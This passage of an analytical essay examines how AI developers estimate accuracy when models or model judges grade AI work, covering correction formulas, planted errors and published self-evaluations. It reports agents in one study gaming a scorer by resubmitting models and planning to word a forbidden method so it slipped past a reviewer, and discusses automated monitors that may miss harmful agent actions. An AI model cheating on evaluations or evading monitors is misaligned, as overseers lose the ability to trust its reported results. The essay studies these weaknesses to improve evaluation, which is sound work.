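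| Majority vote over samples | Not against the majority answer | No | No | Repeats the error |
| Self-critique against a rubric or constitution | Sometimes | Partly: people write the rules, but the model applies them | No | Repeats the error wherever the model supplies the facts |
| Grader from the same family | Usually | Partly | No | Evidence of unknown strength |
| Grader from another family | Usually | Partly, and often no more than the same family | No | Evidence of unknown strength |
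| Consistency check | Yes | Yes | No | Can expose errors but can't establish correctness |
| Running code, proof checker or retrieved record | Yes | Yes, unless the model wrote the tests, the formal statement or the record | No | Avoids the error, for whatever it checks |
| Planted errors and questions with known answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for similar errors | Avoids the error |
| Human-labelled sample | Yes | Yes, unless the labellers relied on the model | Yes, for similar questions | Avoids the error |

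The last two methods can also rescue the first five, by measuring how often the grader's verdicts are wrong.

### When the model has the last word

A model that rereads its answer can catch slips that it wouldn't make twice, such as a dropped minus sign, but it will probably repeat its misconceptions.

In a majority vote over a model's answers, disagreement is a useful sign that the model is uncertain, but the vote selects the majority answer even if it is wrong.

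People usually write the rubrics and constitutions, which makes them seem more independent, but the model still supplies any facts or judgements that they leave open. The developer can learn more from a self-critique by having people check its objections. If they confirm 45 out of 50, she has evidence of the critic's reliability that the objections alone couldn't give her.

### Does a grader from another family help?

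You still have to measure how well a grader performs when it comes from another company, even though shared errors are a good reason to distrust graders from the model's own family. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges assess answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B to questions with an answer key. The judges were Gemma 4 31B, from the same family, and Mistral Large, from a different one. Both saw the model's reasoning but not the letter of its final choice.

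| Subject | Gemma judge: right answers approved | Gemma judge: wrong answers approved | Mistral judge: right answers approved | Mistral judge: wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | 24% | 89% | 49% |
| Biology | 75% | 57% | 75% | 65% |
| Law | 77% | 38% | 86% | 72% |
| Engineering | 48% | 11% | 71% | 36% |

The Gemma judge approved fewer wrong answers than the Mistral judge in all four subjects. This doesn't show that using a judge from the same model family is harmless, since Gemma may just be the better judge. But a developer who had chosen Mistral for its independence would have let more errors through. In engineering, though, the Gemma judge also rejected more than half of the right answers.

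In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview use a rubric to score responses from eight Gemini models, including itself, for sycophancy, meaning how far they went to please the user. Each response received three separate votes. Keough then compared 582 of the scores with those of DeepSeek V3, a model from another company. The Gemini judge was stricter by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and it was slightly harsher on models of its own generation than on older ones.

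That is some evidence against favouritism. However, the judge's own responses received the best average score of the eight models, and Keough says his data can't resolve this conflict of interest. A strict judge can also be inaccurate, because it may miss the same mistakes as a lenient one.

### What can a consistency check show?

If a model answers yes to both "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", at least one answer is wrong. We can tell this without looking up the capital. It follows from logic and the fact that Australia has only one capital, so the model can't pass the test by trusting its own opinion of either answer.

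This makes consistency checks useful for questions that nobody can yet answer. If a developer asks 1,000 pairs of questions like these and finds 120 contradictions, she knows that at least 120 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. But she can't put an upper limit on the errors, because a model that says yes to Sydney and no to Canberra is consistent and wrong both times.

A grader can give the same verdicts every time it is run and still often be wrong. Fiedler found the Gemma judge so consistent in early tests that he ran it only once on each answer. Yet in biology it approved 57% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and only 75% of the right ones.

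### Code, proofs and records

Some checks don't rely on a model's opinion. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Ding and colleagues rank ways to verify research by AI systems, with proof assistants at the top, physical experiments and tests that run code just below, and a model's own opinion in the lowest group. They give the example of FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch has produced new mathematical results, and the model's confidence in its proposals played no part in deciding which to keep.

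But a proof assistant can't check whether a formal statement captures what the developer wants. Suppose a developer wants proof that a program sorts lists of numbers, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, so a useless program could have a valid proof. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and a person has to notice if it doesn't. The risk of such an omission is greater if the model wrote the statement itself, as it is when a model writes the tests for its own program.

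Physical experiments also need interpretation. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified its products.

Records such as atlases, court judgments or product catalogues can provide a standard that the model didn't write. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses source documents in this way to evaluate long reports. A language model writes questions with answers drawn from the documents, and a good report should contain those answers. Li and colleagues warn about "circular judgments", in which the same model writes a text and scores it. They found that drawing the answers from documents and using a model from a different family protected their method from this problem in a test designed to expose it.

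The document provides the fact, but a model must still decide whether a report contains it. Li and colleagues used their questions to rank systems, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.734 with one based on questions written by people, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation fell to 0.505 when people also did the marking, which suggests that automatic marking introduces its own errors.

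A citation is a useful check only if someone reads the source. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) describes a 2023 study of four AI search engines in which only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Newer systems may do better, but a developer can't find that out just by counting citations.

### Planted errors and questions with known answers

A developer can test her grader directly on answers she already knows to be right or wrong. She might take 200 answers that she has confirmed in reference books, change a date or a number in 100 of them, and shuffle all 200. The grader's verdicts on the two groups give its hit rate and false-approval rate on this test.

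Software can also generate questions together with their answers. Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *TimeSeriesExamAgent* for time series, which are measurements taken over time, such as daily temperatures. For each possible answer, a program creates data that make that answer true. For instance, it may insert an unusual spike and ask what kind of anomaly the data contain. The program therefore fixes the correct answer before any model sees the question. Gwiazda and colleagues tested how well models answer, but the developer could test a grader by showing it each question with a right or a wrong answer.

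For real data such as heart recordings, Gwiazda and colleagues had one language model write the question templates and another check them. They discarded any template on which weaker models did better than stronger ones, since this usually means the template is faulty. The rule is sensible, but it could also remove a good question that stronger models get wrong because they share a misconception. A developer would need such questions to find errors that her answerer and grader share.

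The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to catch than the errors the model makes itself. A grader that approves only 20% of planted errors may approve far more of the model's own.

### How do measured error rates correct the approval rate?

Once the developer has measured the hit rate, *t*, and the false-approval rate, *f*, she can work backwards from the self-approval rate, *q*, to the model's accuracy, *a*. Rearranging the equation for *q* from earlier gives:

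*a* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) specifies that *t* and *f* must differ, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

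The developer's self-approval rate is 0.85. If her grader's hit rate is 0.95, the accuracy depends on the false-approval rate as follows.

| False-approval rate, *f* | Calculation | Accuracy, *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.33 |

If she knows only that *f* is between 0.40 and 0.50, she can still place the accuracy between 78% and 82%. If *f* is between 0.70 and 0.80, the range widens to 33% to 60%. The corrected estimate is divided by *t* − *f*, and this difference is smaller in the second case, so any measurement error has a larger effect. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the difference, known as Youden's J, alongside any corrected estimate.

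Underestimating the false-approval rate makes the model seem more accurate than it is. If the developer used a rate of 0.20 from planted errors when the true rate was 0.45, she would calculate an accuracy of 87% instead of 80%. Even if *f* were zero, the accuracy could be no higher than 0.85/0.95, or about 89%. Knowing the hit rate therefore lets her calculate the model's maximum possible accuracy, but she also needs the false-approval rate to calculate its actual accuracy.

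The most direct way to measure both rates is to have people label a random sample of the model's answers. Suppose they label 200 answers, 160 right and 40 wrong. The grader approves 95% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected estimate. For these figures, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 89%.

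She could also ignore the grader and use only the labels, which give 160 correct answers out of 200, or 80%, with an interval from about 74% to 86%. Adding the grader's 1,000 verdicts made the estimate less precise, because she had only 40 wrong answers from which to measure the grader's false-approval rate. If the grader had approved only 10% of the wrong answers, the corrected estimate would have been slightly more precise than the one from the labels alone.

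Real judges often fall short of that standard. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and treated the votes as the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, none of the judges made the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the standard on another test, AlpacaEval.

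With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, human labellers marked only three items as nonexistent, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Prediction-powered inference is safer with a poor grader. It starts with the share of labelled answers that people marked correct, then adjusts it based on the difference between the grader's approval rates on all the answers and on the labelled ones. In the version Fiedler recommends, the adjustment shrinks as the grader gets worse, so a useless grader leaves the original share almost unchanged.

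The developer can't use any of these corrections to find out which answers are right. The catalogue judge made 24 mistakes, but 8 were in one direction and 16 in the other, so they partly cancelled out and shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. Someone who wanted to know the overall rate could accept that error, but anyone relying on one of the 24 wrong verdicts would have been misled.

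### How can a small labelled set support a decision?

Sometimes the developer needs a decision instead of an estimate. Suppose she will release the model only if fewer than 25% of its answers are wrong. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues provide a test for this that limits the risk of passing a bad model. It starts by assuming that the model fails too often, and passes it only if the grader's verdicts would be very unlikely under that assumption. They count rejections, but the steps are equivalent if she counts approvals:

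1. People label 200 answers, and the developer measures the grader's rates on them. As before, *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.45.
2. She calculates the approval rate she would expect if exactly 25% of answers were wrong. This is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.45, or 0.825.
3. She adds a safety margin. For a 5% risk of passing a bad model, the margin is 1.645 standard errors.
4. She passes the model only if its approval rate is above the total.

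With *c* for the expected approval rate and *r* for the limit of 0.25, the standard error is:

√( *c*(1 − *c*)/1000 + *r*²*f*(1 − *f*)/40 + (1 − *r*)²*t*(1 − *t*)/160 )

The first term covers chance variation in the grader's 1,000 verdicts. The other two cover the uncertainty in *f*, estimated from 40 wrong answers, and in *t*, estimated from 160 right ones. The standard error is about 0.026 and the margin about 0.043, so the model needs at least 869 approvals. It has 850, so it doesn't pass.

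If the developer had known the grader's rates exactly, only the first term would have remained. The model would have needed 845 approvals and would have passed. Feng and colleagues call the disadvantage of having to estimate the rates the "Oracle Gap", and the main way to reduce it is to collect more labels.

They prove that the risk of passing a bad model is at most the chosen 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. The limit is therefore approximate, and they warn that it may be less accurate with extremely few labels or very rare failures. The proof assumes that the human labels are correct and both sets of answers are independent random samples from the same source. The developer must also choose her grader using different data, because if she tried ten graders on the same 200 labels and kept the one that let the model pass, the risk would be higher than 5%.

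Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on three tasks: detecting toxic comments, detecting hate speech and judging whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Over 1,000 repetitions with fresh samples, the rate of false passes stayed under control. The method recognised good models more often than a test using only human labels, but only when the judge was good enough. If 20% of the developer's model's answers are wrong, a grader that approves 10% of wrong answers would meet their condition, but one that approves 45% would not. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better, especially with poor judges.

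In one of the paper's examples, a small hate-speech classifier passed when it should have failed. It was wrong 41% of the time, and the limit was 30%. In a sample of 25 human labels, the judge had flagged all of the classifier's mistakes and 53% of its correct decisions. At those rates, the judge would flag about 67% of the decisions of a classifier at the limit. It flagged only 45% of this one's, so the classifier passed. The small sample had overstated how often the judge flags decisions, which made 45% look low.

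### When do measured error rates stop applying?

A judge's error rates measured on one subject may be wrong for another. In Fiedler's study, the Mistral judge approved 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers in engineering and 72% in law. A developer who applied the engineering rate to legal questions would greatly overestimate Gemma 3's accuracy on them.

The judge's error rates can also change with the model being judged. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 77% of the time and another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was right 72% of the time. The Mistral judge approved 70% of Gemma's answers and 83% of Qwen's, which put the worse model ahead. Fiedler corrected both numbers using error rates measured only on Qwen. This gave 24% for Gemma and 58% for Qwen, which widened Qwen's false lead from 13 points to 34. Using error rates measured on Gemma didn't give a useful estimate of its accuracy either.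 The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the confidence interval ran from 0% to 100%.

A change in accuracy alone does not cause this problem. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if the labelled sample contains a different share of right answers, as long as *t* and *f* stay the same. But if the new questions produce subtler mistakes, *f* will probably rise.

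Easy cases can hide a grader's weakness. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which automatic and human rankings of 75 systems had a correlation of 0.89, but only 0.51 among the top 20. Much of the overall agreement came from systems so poor that almost any judge would rank them low. A sample full of obvious mistakes would make the developer's grader look good in the same way.

Labels can also lose their independence if the people who provide them consult the model. In the example of the 200 labelled answers, the grader approved 18 of the 40 wrong ones. If the labellers accept every answer the grader approves and check only the rest carefully, they will mark those 18 as correct. The grader's false-approval rate will then appear to be zero, and the developer will calculate an accuracy of 89% instead of 80%. She will have repeated Roxanne's mistake despite using human labels, a measured error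 rate and a standard formula. She can prevent this by hiding the grader's verdicts from the labellers and giving them reference books instead of the model.

Value judgements may have no agreed answer to measure against. People can check whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine, but they may reasonably disagree about whether its tone is preachy. Lee and colleagues assume that human judges either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Such a rule produces labels, but it doesn't make the minority wrong. Feng and colleagues caution that any bias in the labels carries over into the result, and that a statistically valid result need not be morally correct. A developer can still measure how often her grader agrees with a particular group of people, but she should report the result as agreement with that group and say who they were.

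### Aren't human labellers an unchecked source too?

A critic might object that the developer, who didn't trust the model's word about its answers, now trusts people whose reliability she hasn't established either. If she has other people check them, someone has to check those people as well. The worry is plausible, since Ding and colleagues put human judgement in the same low group as model opinion.

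Human labels can be poor evidence. Keough discloses that he was one of his five raters and that three were family members. The raters also agreed with one another much less than their consensus agreed with the judge. He therefore treats their scores as a consistency check rather than independent ground truth.

But the developer can check her labellers by including questions whose answers she knows, and by having two people label each answer without seeing each other's verdicts. These checks can show that a labeller is unreliable, and they don't rely on the labellers' own opinion of their work. A labeller with an atlas also doesn't need to be an expert on capitals, because the label depends mainly on what is printed in the atlas.

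The kind of mistake the labellers make also matters. Suppose they get 10 of the 200 labels wrong. If their mistakes are independent of the grader's, they might mark 8 of the 160 right answers as wrong and 2 of the 40 wrong answers as right. The corrected accuracy would be 77%, a little below the true 80%. If all 10 mistakes are instead wrong answers that both the grader and the labellers marked as right, the corrected accuracy rises to 85%. Independent human mistakes are therefore less worrying than mistakes that match the model's, because they are less likely to hide its faults.

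None of this ends the regress completely, since the developer still relies on her own eyesight and memory. Barnett would exempt those faculties from checking, and Van Cleve would accept some circularity. A sceptic who rejects both answers has the same reason to doubt the human labels as to doubt the dipstick, the atlas and the model's 850 approvals. The developer has a narrower doubt, about whether the grader misses the answerer's mistakes. She can check that with labels from people who haven't seen the grader's verdicts.

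## Do AI developers' published self-evaluations commit the error?

AI companies now publish figures that their own models helped produce. A company would repeat Roxanne's error if its only evidence that a model works well or grades well were the model's grades of its own work. It can avoid the error by publishing those grades and explaining their limits, without claiming that they certify anything.

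### How much of its own development does Claude lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an article in the newspaper Mint, the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

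Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an Italian report, describes a Claude-based agent that catalogued 15,000 tasks. The estimate of how much of the work Claude had done therefore depended partly on Claude's own output. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

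The ratings concern who did a task, not how well it was done, so this isn't bootstrapping. A task that Claude led and botched would still count towards the 26%. The index therefore doesn't show that Claude is a reliable researcher, and Anthropic did not conclude that it does.

The ratings could still be wrong, and the correction for an imperfect grader applies to them too. Suppose the rater correctly marks 90% of the tasks that Claude led, but also marks 10% of the other tasks as led by Claude. The true share would then be (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. If the rater wrongly marked 20% of the other tasks, the true share would be under 9%.

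The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because a rater that readily credited Claude with other people's work would have done so then too, yet the share was below 1%. If Anthropic used the same rater and scale both times, the rater can't have wrongly marked more than about 1% of tasks in February. It may make more mistakes now, since much of the work is at AL3 and a rater could easily confuse close direction with supervision. But rater error could explain most of the increase only if the rater had become much more lenient.

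Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems, partly so that they can monitor figures like these. In November, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an outside assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from it, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Relying on those conclusions isn't circular, because METR is a separate judge, but readers have to take its interpretation of the evidence largely on trust.

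Surveying staff instead of asking Claude wouldn't necessarily give a better answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February, cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated responses from such surveys.

Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August, according to Mint, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. If those were the only harmful ones, the monitor was perfect. If the agents made 100,000 harmful decisions, it missed at least 79% of them. The block rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show that the agents are safe.

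A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Those 50 can reveal false alarms but not harmful actions that neither system noticed. To estimate how many such actions the monitors miss, Anthropic would need to plant some. Business Today uses the figures to show how monitoring has to develop as agents take on longer tasks. This is a more modest claim than saying that the agents behave well.

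### What does a rising success rate show?

Another Anthropic post, *When AI builds itself*, is closer to the case of the developer's 850 approvals. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the post cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A language model judged whether the sessions had succeeded.

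If that judge's error rates stayed the same, a rising success rate would be good evidence of improvement and would understate its size. With a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-approval rate of 0.45, each 10-point rise in approvals would mean a 20-point rise in accuracy. But the error rates may well change if a more capable model makes subtler mistakes. Switching to a newer judge would also make the earlier and later figures hard to compare.

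Anthropic's post includes evidence that doesn't depend on this judge. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. The published results are an independent standard, so the improvement is real for that kind of task, but it doesn't show that the judge was right about the open-ended sessions. The success rate based on the judge's verdicts is therefore evidence of unknown strength. Relying on it would be bootstrapping only if the judge were also a Claude model and Anthropic treated its verdicts as established facts about Claude's reliability.

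OpenAI has made a different kind of claim. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They point out that Sol's 81-page system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, doesn't mention this. OpenAI's commercial interest in the claim is a reason to want more evidence. But the claim, as they describe it, isn't circular, because it is a company's statement about its staff's time and doesn't rely on Sol's opinion of its own work.

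### Can Claude assess research done by Claude?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of other models. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The study covered ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model from another developer for about half an hour, and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. It could then see its score and try again.

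The researchers claim that the best methods substantially reduced all ten behaviours while largely preserving the models' other abilities. The agents didn't grade their own proposals. Some tests used fixed rules and others used a language model as the judge. Before accepting a test, the researchers inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. That would catch a badly flawed test, though 25 correct labels in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

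For each behaviour, the researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents, in files their user account couldn't open. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test in all ten cases. The methods could easily have failed this check. When the researchers let agents work towards just one test of resistance to hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Of two similar tests it hadn't been scored on, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

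The check on other abilities was weaker. A method failed only if a model's score fell too far for chance to be a likely explanation. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every method passed. Chen and colleagues explain that the drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points for a method to fail. They concede that passing rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that the model's abilities are unchanged.

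They also ran audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated conversations to provoke the bad behaviour and then scored the responses. Nobody had chosen the methods by their audit scores, so the agents had no chance to adapt to this judge. The audits are a useful second test but not a fully independent one, because the judge and the agents were both Claude models and may make the same mistakes about what counts as deception, for example.

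In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on a similar audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score this time, so the 65% is less informative than the audit scores in the main experiment. It is also likely to be too high because it is the best of more than 50 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten behaviours and doesn't directly apply to the model's alignment as a whole.

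The study relies most heavily on Claude's judgement to detect cheating. An Opus 4.8 monitor read the code that Opus 4.8 agents submitted, and Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on runs that a later scan had flagged. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In others, agents had planned to describe a forbidden method so that it would get past the reviewer.

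The 2.4% is a minimum, assuming the 39 verdicts are right. The true rate would be about 3% if the monitor catches 80% of cheating, and about 12% if it catches only 20%. The statement that no reported method involved cheating is limited in the same way, since it covers only cheating that Opus 4.8 recognised. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might evade it. They suggest testing monitors against simulated cheats, which would measure how many they miss.

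The study uses fallible graders cautiously. Its main claim rests on tests that the agents couldn't see and could have failed, but its estimate of cheating depends on a grader whose error rates it doesn't establish. The conclusion also applies only to behaviour that people already know how to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research deals with problems that lack such tests, and that automating it could produce systematic errors which both people and agents overlook. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't.

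### Earlier models and endorsements

Developers can also assess a new model by comparing it with an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The card adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

This comparison depends on how good the assessment of Fable 5 was. If the tests missed a problem in Fable 5, they would probably miss it in Opus 5 too, and a report that they found nothing new would still be true. Where Claude models grade Claude's responses, they might overlook the same fault in both Fable 5 and Opus 5. Human reviewers could check for this by labelling a sample of responses from each model.

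A model's approval of its own principles would be even weaker evidence. If Anthropic asked Claude whether the constitution used in its training was good and accepted a favourable answer as proof, the company would come close to self-verification. Training on the document would make approval likely whether or not the principles were good. An objection would be more informative, since the model would have raised it despite the training.

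### What happened when outside experts did the grading?

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, where there is no test score to raise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

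They rejected both papers, which received scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but had drawn broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets.

The agents had also received reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts, but it was more lenient and usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

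Self-checking did work in one respect. The researchers found five cases in the logs in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check such work, had caught all five. But five cases aren't many, and a mistake that fooled the main agent might also have been harder for the researchers to find.

The experts' verdicts didn't depend on the model, but they could still be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews so that others could judge them, and repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways.

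Even with outside experts, the study couldn't show how well the AI reviewer judges research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring the reviewer's hit rate would require good papers too.
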